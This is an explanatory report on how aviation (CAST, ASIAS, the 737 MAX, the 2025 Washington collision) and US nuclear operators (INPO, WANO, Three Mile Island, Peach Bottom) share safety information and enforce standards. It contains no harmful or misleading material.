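Airliners carry equipment that detects other aircraft and, if a collision seems likely, issues a resolution advisory, an instruction to climb or descend. At Denver, where aircraft can approach parallel runways 16L and 16R side by side, those approaching one runway were triggering these advisories in aircraft approaching the other.

In 2022, ASIAS analysts supported an FAA and industry team assessing the risk of a collision there. The team's work led to a new approach to 16R, offset three degrees from the line of the runway. Five nautical miles out, that moves an aircraft about 1,600 feet to the side. The FAA published a notice about the collision risk and the measures against it the following year.

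ASIAS describes this as the end of a decade-long effort. Peggy Gilligan, who then ran aviation safety at the FAA, had told FlightGlobal that CAST could go from finding a problem to a targeted fix in about three months. Some fixes may have been that quick, but changing an approach at a busy airport means redesigning a procedure that controllers and many airlines use. ASIAS doesn't give the number of alarms before and after the change, so the Denver case is stronger evidence that pooled data can lead to a fix than it is that the fix worked.

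### How much of the fall in deaths belongs to CAST?

CAST's best-known result is an 83% drop in the fatality risk of US commercial aviation between 1998 and 2008, slightly more than its 80% goal. Published accounts differ on what the figure measures. ASIAS's history describes it as a drop in the rate of fatal accidents, which CAST had already reported by the fall of 2007, but in December 2007 AeroSafety World put the reduction at 73%.

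The lower figure came from a model in which CAST's measurement team weighted each past accident by its severity and estimated how much each safety project would have reduced the risk of that accident. Suppose one crash killed everybody on board and counts as 1, while another killed half and counts as 0.5. If a new alarm would have had a 60% chance of preventing the first and no effect on the second, it would remove 0.6 of the total 1.5, or 40% of the risk. If only half the fleet had the alarm, it would remove 20%.

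This is a sensible way to decide what to do next, but it is weak evidence of what CAST achieved because it depends on experts' estimates of how well their own fixes would have worked in past crashes. The 83% figure is usually presented as a fall in actual risk, which makes it a better measure of safety, but it does not separate CAST's contribution from other causes.

Luck explains some of the decline. The White House set the goal after an unusually bad run of accidents, so there would probably have been fewer in the following years anyway. The period also ends just before February 2009, when a Colgan Air flight crashed near Buffalo and killed 50 people. But luck alone is a poor explanation for the almost 16 years that followed, when US passenger airlines had no crash that killed more than one passenger.

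SKYbrary's *Commercial Aviation Safety Team (CAST)* credits the 83% to CAST "along with new aircraft, regulations, and other activities". Terrain warning systems show how hard it is to divide the credit. In December 1995 an American Airlines jet hit a ridge near Cali, Colombia, killing 159 people. SKYbrary's *TAWS* (2006) recounts that the National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB) then asked the FAA to examine an improved system that warns pilots of high ground ahead, and to require it if it worked. CAST made the system its first safety enhancement, and the FAA made it compulsory. The manufacturers, the accident investigators, the regulator and CAST can all claim some of the credit for the crashes it prevented.

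Countries outside CAST are a poor comparison for judging its effect on safety because they copied its measures. By 2007 China had committed to 27 of CAST's safety enhancements, and more than 12,000 pilots in the Americas had received training based on its work on approach and landing.

The pooled data can explain very little of the 83% fall to 2008. ASIAS began only in October 2007, and CAST adopted its first enhancements based on ASIAS data in 2009. The first enhancements that came entirely from such data, without an accident or incident to prompt them, were adopted in 2014 and dealt with aircraft straying from satellite-guided departure routes. In its first decade CAST worked mainly from accident reports, so the fall is evidence for the value of rivals agreeing on fixes rather than of pooling data on near misses.

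The DOT Inspector General's audits of ASIAS in 2013 and 2021 don't close this gap, because they examined how well the FAA was building and using the system. By January 2013 the FAA had completed seven of the in-depth studies that members can request. The 2021 audit found that the FAA still had no robust way to prioritize requests for analysis. The Washington Times (2013) reported that FAA officials responded to the earlier audit by saying the system had helped them adopt 16 major safety initiatives. Some of those initiatives may have prevented accidents, but prevented accidents can't be observed directly.

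### Did CAST meet its second goal?

In 2011 CAST set out to halve the fatality risk again between 2010 and 2025. FlightGlobal reported this as a drop from one chance in 113 million of dying on a flight to one in 225 million. These figures probably understate the risk by a factor of ten. The FAA's official target for September 2025, given in *Aviation Safety*, was fewer than 4.4 deaths per 100 million people on board, or about one in 23 million, which matches FlightGlobal's figure apart from rounding and the position of the decimal point.

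By the FAA's measure, US airlines missed the target for the year to September 2025. They carry roughly a billion people a year, so the target was equivalent to a limit of about 44 deaths. In January 2025, 64 people on one flight died when it collided with a helicopter at Washington. In most of the preceding years, no passengers died in airline crashes, and the average since 2010 would be well below the target.

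At rates this low, a single year's figure depends mostly on whether an airliner crashed that year. Worldwide rates also depend heavily on a few crashes. IATA (2026) put the global fatality risk at 0.06 per million flights in 2024 and 0.17 in 2025, and two crashes accounted for over 77% of the deaths on board in 2025. Missing the target because of one collision is therefore weak evidence about CAST's other work. The collision itself is more informative, because so many people had foreseen it.

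### The 737 MAX: what Boeing did not tell its customers

A sharing system can fail because someone who knows about a hazard doesn't tell the people at risk, or because people who know about it don't act. The 737 MAX crashes began with a failure to share information.

Lion Air Flight 610 crashed off Indonesia in October 2018, and Ethiopian Airlines Flight 302 crashed near Addis Ababa in March 2019, killing 346 people in total. Both aircraft were nearly new Boeing 737 MAXs. In each case, a faulty reading from a single sensor activated software called MCAS, which repeatedly pushed the nose down while the pilots tried to raise it. Boeing had added MCAS because the new model's larger engines changed how the plane handled.

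Boeing had early signs of the danger. According to the House Transportation Committee's September 2020 final report, a Boeing test pilot took more than ten seconds to respond when MCAS activated by mistake in a simulator in 2012, and judged the result catastrophic. In 2017 Boeing discovered that an alert for disagreement between the two sensors did not work on most of the aircraft, but it did not tell the FAA or the airlines until after the Lion Air crash.

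Airlines and pilots knew even less about MCAS itself. Boeing had left it out of the pilots' manual with the FAA's agreement, and first described it to airlines in November 2018, after the first crash. In January 2021, in settling a criminal charge, Boeing admitted that two of its technical pilots had deceived the FAA group that decides how much training pilots need.

Competition with Airbus gave Boeing a strong commercial reason to present MCAS as a minor change. Airbus launched a more fuel-efficient version of its A320 in December 2010, and in July 2011 American Airlines, a loyal Boeing customer, ordered 260 Airbus jets. Within weeks Boeing had committed to putting new engines on the 737 instead of designing a new aircraft. One selling point of the resulting 737 MAX was that existing 737 pilots could switch to it without training in a simulator. The House committee found that Boeing had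 promised Southwest Airlines a discount of $1 million per aircraft if the FAA required such training.

Boeing withheld information from its own customers and its regulator, which it could do without hiding a safety lesson from Airbus. The noncompetition norm covers safety lessons shared between rivals, but they can still compete on price, delivery dates and training costs, and each of these can give a company a reason to keep quiet about a hazard.

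Lion Air also had a near miss the night before the crash, when a different crew on the same aircraft had the same malfunction and survived by switching off the motor that moves the tail surface. Indonesia's investigators found that this crew's written report left out important details, including their use of the emergency procedure. The next morning's pilots took off without knowing about it. A fuller report within the airline might have helped them, though a national data pool could hardly have done so overnight.

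The FAA also failed to act on the risk it identified after the first crash. Its analysis in December 2018 estimated that, without a fix, the MAX could have about 15 more fatal crashes over the life of the fleet. The FAA had ordered airlines to remind pilots of the emergency procedure, and it let the aircraft keep flying while Boeing worked on new software. The second crash came three months after the analysis.

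In 2019, ASIAS searched its data on the MAX for cases where the tail surface moved without the pilots' command. But its data come mainly from US operators, and neither MAX crash involved a US operator. Gilligan had described CAST and ASIAS as strategic tools and said that the FAA had other ways to catch urgent problems, such as binding orders to airlines. Voluntary sharing was not supposed to replace the regulator's duty to examine a new design.

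### The Washington collision: thousands of warnings

On the evening of January 29, 2025, an Army Black Hawk helicopter collided with American Airlines Flight 5342, a regional jet operated by PSA Airlines and about to land at Reagan National Airport. All 67 people on the two aircraft died. It was the deadliest US aviation accident since November 2001, according to the NTSB's *Systemic Failures Led to Midair Collision Over Potomac River in Washington* (2026).

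The helicopter was flying along Route 4, a charted path down the Potomac that passed under the approach to runway 33. A helicopter over the eastern shoreline at the route's maximum altitude of 200 feet would have been about 75 feet from a landing airplane. The FAA had never designed the route to keep helicopters and landing airplanes apart, but three Army pilots told investigators they had assumed the route did so. Two of four PSA pilots interviewed by the NTSB did not know the helicopter routes existed.

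Several organizations had records of close calls near the airport:

| Record | What it contained | Use before the collision |
|---|---|---|
| Pilots' reports to their airlines | 85 reports of close calls with helicopters, February 2020 to October 2024 | Airlines reviewed their own pilots' reports |
| Collision alarms, from ground receivers | About 15 a month within 10 nautical miles | Available to ASIAS, which did not actively monitor them |
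| An FAA system that detects risky encounters | About 390 a month within one nautical mile sideways and 400 feet vertically | FAA staff reviewed reports one by one; ASIAS did not actively monitor the data |
| FAA radar data | 348 encounters within 500 feet on two helicopter routes, January 2018 to February 2025 | The FAA did not use them to track close encounters |
| Army safety reports | No near misses near the airport | None |

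An early count that the NTSB released, reported by KBIA (2025), gives a sense of scale. Between October 2021 and December 2024, airliners and helicopters came close to each other 15,214 times, or about once for every 62 commercial flights into or out of the airport. In 85 of these cases they were less than 1,500 feet apart sideways and 200 feet vertically. (The 85 pilots' reports in the table are a separate count.)

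Some operators that could have used this information did not have it. The Army took no part in ASIAS, did not request the FAA's data and had no program for analyzing its helicopters' flights, so it didn't know how often its crews flew too high. In *Midair Collision Involving US Army PAT25 and PSA Airlines Flight 5342*, the NTSB's presentation on the safety data, Price (2026) reported that 49% of helicopters on Route 4 exceeded the altitude limits at least once. PSA belonged to ASIAS but had no access to the FAA's data on how close aircraft had come to each other.

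Helicopter crews often didn't know they had been in a near miss. The collision alarm sounds in the airliner, but the helicopter's pilots hear nothing unless their aircraft carries the same equipment. The FAA had no established process for telling them. When one helicopter operator learned that its aircraft had set off alarms, it changed its procedures. This is good evidence that sharing the alarm data with the Army could have reduced the danger.

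But the FAA's air traffic organization, which could have moved the route, had access to most of these records. Its automatic system produced 874 reports of possible risks around the airport between June 2022 and May 2025, and reviewers classified none of them as a near midair collision. According to the NTSB, they judged events largely by whether anyone had broken a rule. Controllers routinely let helicopter pilots take responsibility for seeing and avoiding other traffic, so two aircraft could pass dangerously close without anyone breaking a rule.

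Controllers had also proposed a solution. In 2013 a military helicopter and a regional jet nearly collided in the same area, and a working group at the airport's control tower recommended moving or removing that section of Route 4. The group repeated the recommendation in later years, but members recalled that senior managers never explained why nothing happened. The group then asked the FAA to mark the dangerous spots on the helicopter chart. The FAA refused because its charting rules reserved "hotspots" for aircraft moving on the ground.

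FAA rules required a yearly review of the helicopter routes, but the agency could not show investigators that anyone had done one for Washington. Some current and former staff said they feared retaliation for raising safety problems. The NTSB's probable cause for the accident included the failure to act on recommendations, the placement of the route, and the failure to review it.

Collision alarms had recorded the same kind of hazard at Washington and Denver. At Denver, analysts took the data to a team that included the FAA and industry, and the team got the approach changed. At Washington, the controllers' working group was informal, and managers could ignore its proposals without giving a reason. The airlines and the Army were not part of a formal process for discussing the helicopter routes. CAST asks its members to send people who can commit their organizations, but the working group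 had no one with that authority.

The FAA took the dangerous section of Route 4 off its charts by March 14, 2025, about six weeks after the collision. The NTSB has since recommended that the FAA promptly tell operators when their aircraft have had a near miss, and that it publish a database of close encounters and their locations. Much of that data could come from radar, which doesn't depend on anyone admitting a mistake, so the FAA could publish it without discouraging pilots from filing confidential reports.

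## How did US nuclear operators come to share operating experience?

In September 1977, a relief valve stuck open at the Davis-Besse nuclear plant in Ohio. The valve sat on the pressurizer, a tank that controls the pressure of the water cooling the reactor, and should have closed after releasing some steam. Instead, cooling water kept escaping. Pressure fell, as expected in a leak, but the water level in the pressurizer rose because steam forming elsewhere in the system pushed water into the tank. The operators apparently trusted the level reading and interfered with the emergency pumps that were adding water. After about 20 minutes, they closed a backup valve, which stopped the leak. The reactor had been running at only 9% of full power, and there were no serious consequences.

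On March 28, 1979, the same kind of valve stuck open at Unit 2 of Three Mile Island in Pennsylvania. Babcock & Wilcox had supplied both reactors, which *Nuclear Energy Activist Toolkit #9* (Lochbaum, 2013) calls nearly identical. A light in the control room showed that the valve had received a signal to close, and the operators took this to mean that it had closed. They worried that the pressurizer was filling up completely, so they cut the emergency water from 1,000 gallons a minute to less than 100. The leak lasted more than two hours, and much of the reactor core was uncovered and severely damaged. President Carter ordered an investigation, and the Kemeny Commission's *Report Of The President's Commission On The Accident At Three Mile Island* concluded that the core would have survived, even with the valve stuck open, if the operators had left the pumps alone.

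Several people had recognized the danger before the accident. More than a year earlier, a Babcock & Wilcox engineer wrote in an internal memorandum that if Davis-Besse had been at full power, the core would quite possibly have lost its water. In January 1978 an official at the Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) pointed out that operators were likely to make this mistake. An engineer at the Tennessee Valley Authority, which also runs nuclear plants, worked out the problem independently and sent the analysis in April 1978 to Babcock & Wilcox, which took nine months to reply. Relief valves had stuck open nine times at plants with Babcock & Wilcox reactors, and the company hadn't told its customers about those failures. The Kemeny Commission found that one senior engineer's warning, which could have prevented the accident, "fell between the cracks" at the company.

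The Tennessee Valley Authority gave its analysis to the manufacturer and the regulator, but neither passed it on to other utilities. Nothing in these findings suggests that a utility was hiding the lesson from a rival, just as United Airlines was not hiding its correction from TWA in 1974.

Passing on operating experience might not have been enough. At Three Mile Island, reports from other plants went to technical analysts who had no nuclear background and no instructions on what to look for. The reports could take months to reach the training department, and sometimes sat there for months more. The department held one two-hour class a year on other plants' experience. A relief valve had also stuck at Three Mile Island a year before the accident, and its staff responded by installing the indicator light that misled operators during the accident.

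### How utility executives founded INPO

By April 1979, eight senior utility executives had formed a committee to direct the industry's response. John Selby, who headed a Michigan utility, described their work later that year in a talk titled *The Electric Industry's Response to Current Events*. He said it was immediately obvious that nuclear power was "on trial, probably for its life".

The committee had the industry's research institute set up a Nuclear Safety Analysis Center to find out what had gone wrong. The center identified about two dozen contributing factors and reported that a small change in almost any one of them would have prevented the damage. It also started Notepad, an electronic message system that utilities could use to alert one another to events. Meanwhile, another industry committee recommended a permanent institute to improve how companies ran their plants. W. S. Lee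 of Duke Power and A. J. Pfister of Salt River Project led the group that set up the institute, which was named INPO.

Selby called participation voluntary, though he expected it to become a condition of insurance. But the slides for a Stanford talk by James Ellis, who later ran INPO, list an "ultimatum" that made membership mandatory. The slides, *Self-Regulation in the US Commercial Nuclear Power Industry* (Ellis, 2015), also credit Lee as the one strong leader behind INPO.

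The industry incorporated INPO before the Kemeny Commission published its report in late 1979. INPO has since written that the commission influenced the decision to create it, which is possible because the executives made their plans while the commission was investigating.

The Kemeny Commission's recommendations closely matched what the industry had already begun. It argued that following government rules does not guarantee safety, so the industry "must also set and police its own standards of excellence". It suggested that INPO, or something like it, could set those standards and send independent evaluators to check that plants met them. It also called for a systematic review of operating experience at all nuclear plants, an international network to spread the results quickly, and realistic deadlines for any changes. It asked the state agencies that set electricity prices to take safety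 costs into account, since a utility may put off a change if it can't recover the cost.

### INPO's four activities

INPO began with a small group of borrowed employees. Its president, Zack Pate, wrote in the International Atomic Energy Agency's bulletin that it had more than 400 specialists by 1986. INPO's *Convention on Nuclear Safety Report* (2007) states that every company with the authority to build or run a commercial nuclear plant in the United States had been a member continuously since INPO was founded. Members fund INPO through dues, and their chief executives make up most of its board.

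INPO's best-known activity is evaluating plants. A team of INPO staff and experienced people from other utilities visits a plant, watches how people work and reviews its records. In 1986 each utility could expect an evaluation about every 15 months. Reliabilityweb's *Learning from the Transformation of Commercial Nuclear Power* later described two-week visits every two years. The team compares the plant with performance objectives that INPO and the industry write together, which are often stricter than the NRC's rules. It then reports strengths and weaknesses, and the plant's managers reply in writing with how they will address the weaknesses.

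The visits also spread knowledge informally. In 2006 utilities lent INPO more than 600 people for short assignments, many of them on these teams, and those people could then use whatever the host plant did better at their own plants. Other utility employees spend 18 to 24 months at INPO. In 2007 employees on loan made up about a third of its technical staff.

INPO also accredits plants' training programs, which the Kemeny Commission had found deficient at Three Mile Island. Each plant needs accreditation for ten programs, which train operators, technicians and other workers. By June 1986, INPO had accredited 190 of the 610 programs at 61 plants (Pate, *Le rôle de l'INPO aux Etats-Unis*). The NRC supported the effort by postponing its own training rules. Today plants must renew each accreditation every six years. Five people decide on each renewal, and three of them must come from outside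 the nuclear utilities. Jeff Place, INPO's executive vice president for industry strategy, said in an interview that accreditation is the only part of INPO's work directly tied to NRC regulation (*Jeff Place on INPO's strategy for industry growth*, Gallier, 2026).

A utility that wants help with a particular problem can ask INPO for an assistance visit. INPO made 102 such visits in 1985, on subjects ranging from water chemistry to radiation protection. Utilities also help one another directly. In 2006, Entergy's River Bend plant in Louisiana had to reduce power and shut down several times because of problems that threatened its reactor fuel. One of its operators contacted Ed McVey, a reactor engineering manager at Exelon, whom he had met through an industry committee. Exelon and Entergy were competitors, but McVey spent a week at River Bend with the full support of his managers, and Reliabilityweb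 reports that the plant successfully adopted his suggestions over the following year.

INPO's remaining activity, analyzing events, is the closest counterpart to the aviation programs.

### From one plant's event to a recommendation for all

The Nuclear Safety Analysis Center started the event-sharing system soon after the accident, and INPO took over managing it on January 1, 1982. INPO's *Significant Event Evaluation and Information Network (SEE-IN)* (1982) describes how the system worked at the time.

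Most of INPO's raw material came from mandatory reports. US plants had to report every event of certain kinds to the NRC, about a fifth of them within 24 hours and the rest within 30 days, and utilities mailed INPO a copy at the same time. The number of these reports had grown from 900 in 1973 to 4,900 in 1981, because there were more plants and stricter rules. An airline pilot may be the only person who knows about a mistake and has to be persuaded to report it, but INPO would usually hear about an event at a nuclear plant anyway. It depended on goodwill for the details, which the official report often left out.

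An event then went through these steps:

1. **Report.** Besides the official report, INPO asked the plant to post important events promptly on Notepad, partly to stop rumors. If the plant didn't, INPO called its designated contact there, asked for an entry, and if necessary sought permission to post a preliminary notice itself.
2. **Screening.** An experienced engineer compared the event with a list of criteria and judged it significant, possibly significant or not significant. Two failures from a common cause made an event significant, while an ordinary leaking seal did not. INPO dropped an event reported to the NRC only if a second, independent reviewer agreed that it was not significant.
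3. **Notice.** INPO posted a short Significant Event Report on Notepad, so that other plants heard about the event before anyone had fully analyzed it. They could add comments or correct mistakes.
4. **Analysis and recommendations.** INPO studied the event with the utility concerned and, where necessary, the reactor's manufacturer. For a major event, it could send a team to the plant for two to five days. If other plants needed to act, INPO sent them a Significant Operating Experience Report explaining what had happened, why it mattered and what to do. A color showed the urgency: red for immediate attention, yellow for prompt and green for normal.
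5. **Response.** Each utility worked out whether the recommendations applied to its own plants and chose its own remedy, which might be new equipment, a revised procedure or more training.
6. **Follow-up.** INPO's evaluators checked at their next visit what the plant had done about the recommendations.

INPO expected only 3 or 4% of events to reach the analysis stage. With about 5,000 reports a year, that would be 150 to 200 events, and some of those would not lead to recommendations. This filtering is a large part of the system's value. After Three Mile Island, the NRC required every utility to review experience at other plants and pass on what mattered to its operators, without sending them so much trivia that they missed the important information.

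A utility on its own would have needed a large staff to read thousands of reports a year. In *Use of INPO See-in Program (Generic Letter No. 82-04)* (1982), the NRC accepted INPO's screening as a substitute for that reading, though each utility still needed its own procedure for getting the results to the right people and acting on recommendations. Sharing was therefore the cheapest way to meet a legal requirement, which gave utilities a practical reason to join in besides any sense of duty to one another.

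The system had little need for de-identified data. The official report named the plant, and INPO's recommendations cited that report. Engineers at other plants could therefore compare the named plant's equipment with their own and telephone its staff, which readers of a de-identified airline report can't do.

In 1983, after investigating events at the Salem plant in New Jersey, the NRC called for better control and use of information about equipment. NUTAC, a committee from 56 of INPO's member utilities, responded with a program to improve how utilities shared this information with each other and how they dealt with manufacturers. Communication between manufacturers and utilities had failed after Davis-Besse, when customers did not learn of the stuck valves although the manufacturer knew about them.

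### What the system would have done with Davis-Besse

The 1977 event happened before INPO existed, but its record is detailed enough to run through the 1982 procedure.

The Davis-Besse event would have met at least three of the criteria for a significant event. It developed in an unexpected way, with the water level rising as the pressure fell. It would have been more dangerous under different conditions, such as full power. And the operators' mistake came from a fundamental misunderstanding of how the plant behaved. The screening sheet classed ordinary personnel errors as not significant, so an INPO reviewer who thought the operators had merely been careless might have set the event aside if it hadn't met the other two criteria. Reviewers could also have noticed that relief valves kept sticking at similar plants, since an unusually high rate of recurrence was another reason to look more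 closely.

INPO would then have posted a notice and begun its analysis. It would probably have called Babcock & Wilcox, where an engineer was already worried about what might happen at full power. The obvious recommendations were to warn operators that a high water level in the pressurizer doesn't prove the reactor has enough, and to train them to recognize a stuck valve. Since the same thing could happen at any plant with this type of reactor, INPO would have had good reason to mark the report red.

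At Three Mile Island, the report would have gone to a designated contact who knew the system, instead of to analysts without nuclear training. The utility would have had to decide whether the recommendations applied, and its reactor was so similar that they clearly did. The NRC's later requirement would also have obliged the utility to tell its operators about anything urgent without waiting for their routine training.

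The follow-up visit might not have prevented the accident. Eighteen months passed between the two events, and INPO would have needed some of that time to write its recommendations. With an evaluation every 15 months, a team could have visited before the plant had time to act, or only after the accident. Evaluations are better at catching a plant that ignores recommendations for years than one that acts a few months late.

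The importance of a report like the one from Davis-Besse is also much clearer in hindsight than it would have been to an engineer reading it the week it arrived. In 1982, it would have been one of about 5,000 reports.

### Who can see what

INPO's members share a great deal with one another and much less with outsiders. INPO described the arrangement in 2007:

| Who | What they can see | On what terms |
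|---|---|---|
| All members | Reports on events, recommendations, and data on performance and equipment failures | To improve operations, not for commercial advantage |
| The evaluated utility | Its own evaluation report and overall score | It must not pass them outside the company |
| The NRC | Selected general documents and equipment data; a plant's evaluation if the plant shows it | Agreements with INPO; plants are free to refuse, though INPO encourages them to agree |
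| Nuclear Electric Insurance Limited, the utilities' collective insurer | Evaluation reports and other data | It reads them at INPO's office, with its members' authorization |
| The public | The event reports that plants must file with the NRC | INPO's evaluations stay confidential |

The ban on using shared information for commercial advantage puts the noncompetition norm in writing. It became more important when states opened their electricity markets and some utilities began to compete. The industry then reaffirmed the exchange of safety information but listed what members need not share, including cost and power marketing data, information about individual employees, and the details of a plant's evaluation.

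Public access to INPO's documents became an issue early on. In 1982 someone requested documents from the NRC under the Freedom of Information Act, the same law that worried airlines. The NRC replied with the numbers and subjects of the INPO event reports it held, and noted that INPO had provided them in confidence. Unlike ASIAS, which keeps its data away from the FAA, INPO gave the regulator some of its documents despite the risk of disclosure, but it kept evaluations at the plants and in its own office.

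Confidentiality does not let a utility hide a reportable problem. If INPO's staff find a defect or violation that federal rules require someone to report, they tell the utility's managers, who can report it themselves. If the utility doesn't, INPO must make sure the NRC finds out. Members therefore know that a frank conversation with INPO could lead to a report to the regulator. The Frontier Model Forum warned in its slides that this risk would discourage sharing. Nuclear operators have less to lose from such a report, because they must already report so much to the NRC.

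Plants sometimes learn of the same problem from both INPO and the NRC. The San Onofre plant in California found errors in a supplier's software for predicting radiation doses outside the plant. The problem was reported on INPO's Notepad, but the NRC also issued a notice to avoid relying on Notepad alone. The NRC asked plants to consider whether the problem affected them but did not require them to respond. INPO expects more from its members when it sends them formal recommendations, even though it has no legal power over them.

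### WANO and plants abroad

An accident abroad can also turn the public against nuclear power, so US operators have a stake in how foreign plants perform. INPO was already screening events at foreign plants in 1982, and by 1986 utilities from 13 other countries were taking part in its work and lending it staff. But the world's operators had no common organization when a reactor exploded at Chernobyl in the Soviet Union in April 1986. In response, they founded the World Association of Nuclear Operators (WANO), ten years after INPO was founded.

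WANO borrowed much of INPO's approach. Teams of peers review members' plants, and WANO issues two kinds of event report. WANO's *Significant Operating Experience Reports (SOERs)* explains that members are expected to carry out the recommendations in SOERs, and that review teams judge how well they have done so. Its Significant Event Reports are advisory. Members must review the lessons but can decide which ones apply. WANO also prepares training presentations so that the lessons reach plant workers as well as the managers who receive the reports.

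WANO works through regional centers. The one in Atlanta shares INPO's headquarters and covers the United States, Canada, Mexico, Romania, South Africa, the United Arab Emirates and some plants in China. Since about 2023, all of these plants have reported the same data, which makes it possible to compare a plant in South Africa with one in Illinois. INPO also sends staff to WANO's offices in London and Paris and to a center WANO is developing in Shanghai.

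The regional structure has also helped the exchange continue during the war in Ukraine. After Russia's full-scale invasion, several utilities moved from WANO's Moscow center to the one in Paris. Place told Gallier that INPO had lent people to the Paris center to help with the extra plants.

### INPO in 2026

INPO now has about 300 employees and another 60 on loan from the industry. Members send it data on everything from individual components to monthly power output, and it no longer relies mainly on periodic visits to find out how a plant is doing. It uses the data to sort plants into four categories. Just under 70% are in the category that needs the least attention, and INPO wants to raise that share to 90% by 2030. Staff at a plant with three reactors can compare them with one another on INPO's website, and the plant's owner can compare its plants with the rest of the industry.

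In 1982 INPO depended heavily on reviewers to notice that similar events kept happening. AI software now labels incoming events by subject, which makes trends easier to find. INPO is working with two other industry organizations on a language model that would draw on more than 40 years of INPO records, the other organizations' research and the NRC's public documents. If it works, an engineer dealing with a sticking valve could ask about similar cases without knowing which plants had them or what the reports were called.

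The companies now developing new reactors are harder to bring into information sharing. In 2015 Ellis listed several reasons why other industries would struggle to copy INPO: nuclear utilities mostly served separate regions, used almost the same technology and had no secrets or intellectual property to protect from one another. Those conditions are weaker among the new companies, which compete for investors and customers with their own designs.

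Many of these companies have joined INPO's program for suppliers, but INPO has had little contact with others, especially the developers of very small reactors. It is drawing up nondisclosure agreements with some developers so they can talk without giving away their designs. Place argues that developers can still learn from existing plants. He told Gallier that people make mistakes at any plant, and that much of the equipment that turns a new reactor's heat into electricity is not new. He also warns developers that a serious event at one plant would create problems for the whole industry. INPO has not yet decided how much developers should share.

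## Why do nuclear operators obey INPO, and has it worked?

INPO has no legal power over the utilities that own nuclear plants. It can't fine them or close a reactor, and any of them may leave. None has left, and INPO expects its members to do what it tells them. In its chapter of the NRC's *The United States of America Tenth National Report for the Convention on Nuclear Safety* (2026), INPO says members must follow the recommendations in its two most serious types of event report. It calls its power to require this "self-regulatory authority", which the utilities' chief executives give to INPO's chief executive through INPO's board.

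The chief executives have therefore given INPO authority over their companies. They obey INPO partly because a bad grade embarrasses them in front of their peers, and partly because of insurance, their liability for one another's accidents, and the NRC's power to close a plant.

### Grades in front of other chief executives

INPO grades each plant from 1, the best, to 5. The national commission on the 2010 Deepwater Horizon oil spill considered INPO as a model for offshore drilling. According to *Changing Business as Usual*, a chapter of the commission's report, INPO's president took the 26 utility chief executives into a private room at a conference each year and told them every plant's grade. Anyone whose plant had received a 4 had to explain it on the spot. At the conference dinner, INPO congratulated only the plants with a 1, an honor that a former chief nuclear officer compared to winning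 an Academy Award.

About 40% of plants had an INPO rating of 1 at the time, 40 to 50% had a 2, and 10 to 15% had a 3 or 4. With 66 plant sites, about seven to ten would have had a 3 or 4. INPO had not given a 5, which leads to a shutdown, since the late 1980s.

At the meeting, executives with poor grades faced peers who were hard to mislead, because they also ran nuclear plants and knew which excuses were plausible. They would see the same peers again the following year. The meeting was not meant to shame anyone, and other companies often offered to lend staff to a struggling plant.

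INPO still gives these grades. It can also place a plant in a category called "Special Focus", which requires the plant to take steps to recover. If a member utility doesn't comply, INPO's chief executive can raise the matter with the utility's chief executive or board, or the utility may have to appear before INPO's own board.

### Insurance and shared liability

Nuclear Electric Insurance Limited (NEIL), the utilities' collective insurer, covers damage to plants and losses when they can't run. It uses INPO's grades to set premiums, so a plant with a top grade pays less. A utility that leaves INPO must promptly tell NEIL and show how it will get equivalent oversight. No utility had left when the oil spill commission reported, but the commission expected that if one did, NEIL's board would quickly discuss withdrawing its coverage. Because the NRC requires plant owners to carry property insurance,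 a utility that lost its coverage could lose its right to operate.

NEIL belongs to the utilities it insures. When a badly run plant has an expensive breakdown, the other members help pay for it, so they have reason to want strict grades and premiums that reflect those grades.

A different arrangement covers harm to the public. Under the Price-Anderson Act, each plant buys an ordinary liability policy. If the claims from an accident exceed that policy's limit, the owners of all large US reactors must contribute. Since 2023 the maximum has been about $158 million per reactor, payable in yearly installments. A company with ten reactors could therefore owe almost $1.6 billion for an accident at another company's plant.

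Jack Devanney, who writes a newsletter on nuclear power and would like insurers to replace the NRC, calls this a "suicide pact". In his account, utilities created INPO because Three Mile Island made them realize that they insured one another. But the sums were much smaller then. *Preparing for the Improbable* (Dubin and Rothwell, 1987) puts the total coverage that the act required at about $660 million. An owner had to contribute at most $5 million per reactor for someone else's accident. A utility stood to lose far more if the public turned against nuclear power and its plants had to close. Shared liability therefore better explains why utilities support INPO today than why they founded it.

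The act also weakens the industry's incentive to be careful, because it limits how much the industry pays for a catastrophe. Hausman (2014), an economist at the University of Michigan, argues that this leaves plant owners' private incentives inadequate and that strict regulation will always be necessary.

### Rees's explanation

Joseph Rees gives the best-known explanation of INPO's influence in *Hostages of Each Other* (1994). Industry officials he quotes say that each utility behaved like an "independent barony" before Three Mile Island. Well-run utilities learned from the accident that badly run ones could ruin them, and Rees argues that they united against this threat.

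INPO then gave the industry a shared idea of what a responsible operator does. NRC inspectors typically check whether a plant has broken a rule, while INPO's evaluators judge whether managers and operators are behaving as people in their positions should. INPO also discourages plants from treating its standards as a checklist. A poor evaluation is a judgment on how well people do their jobs, and it comes from colleagues whose respect they want. Rees calls this approach communitarian regulation.

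Rees also thought that peer pressure worked because the NRC backed it. INPO formally meets the NRC four times a year and notifies it of serious problems at particular plants. The GAO, which audits federal agencies for Congress, noted that the industry had not created INPO to replace the NRC as regulator.

Devanney disagrees. He claims that plants would run no worse if the NRC disappeared, because INPO's inspectors are experienced operators and know where to look. One of his readers, who had been through both kinds of inspection, recalled that plant staff would "bend over backwards" to please INPO but would fight the NRC when they thought they were right. This fits Devanney's view that operators respect INPO more, but it doesn't show what they would do without the NRC.

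### What happened at Peach Bottom

INPO's dispute with the Philadelphia Electric Company over its Peach Bottom plant is the best-documented case of INPO enforcing its standards. INPO's president, Zack Pate, set out the history in a letter to a committee of the company's board.

| Date | Event |
|---|---|
| December 1984 | INPO finds declining performance and tells the company's two top executives |
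| December 1985 | INPO evaluates the plant earlier than normal and gives it the lowest grade, 5 |
| April 1986 | Pate meets the two executives privately |
| October 1986 | INPO finds some improvement and raises the grade to 4 |
| March 1987 | The NRC orders the plant to shut down after reports that operators slept on duty |
| September 1987 | INPO lowers the grade to 5 again |
| January 1988 | Pate writes to the board's committee |

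At the private meeting in April 1986, Pate raised a recent mistake with the control rods, which regulate the nuclear reaction. Similar mistakes had already happened at other companies' plants, but Peach Bottom's managers had not used that experience to train their operators.

INPO's warnings didn't fix the plant's problems in the 27 months before the shutdown. The oil spill commission credited INPO's concerns with prompting the NRC to act, but Pate gave a different account in his letter. The company had hired six engineers from General Electric to make the operators more professional. The engineers told the company's managers what they were seeing, and when that didn't help, they went to the NRC. INPO had criticized how the crews were supervised, but it learned how badly the crews were behaving only after the shutdown.

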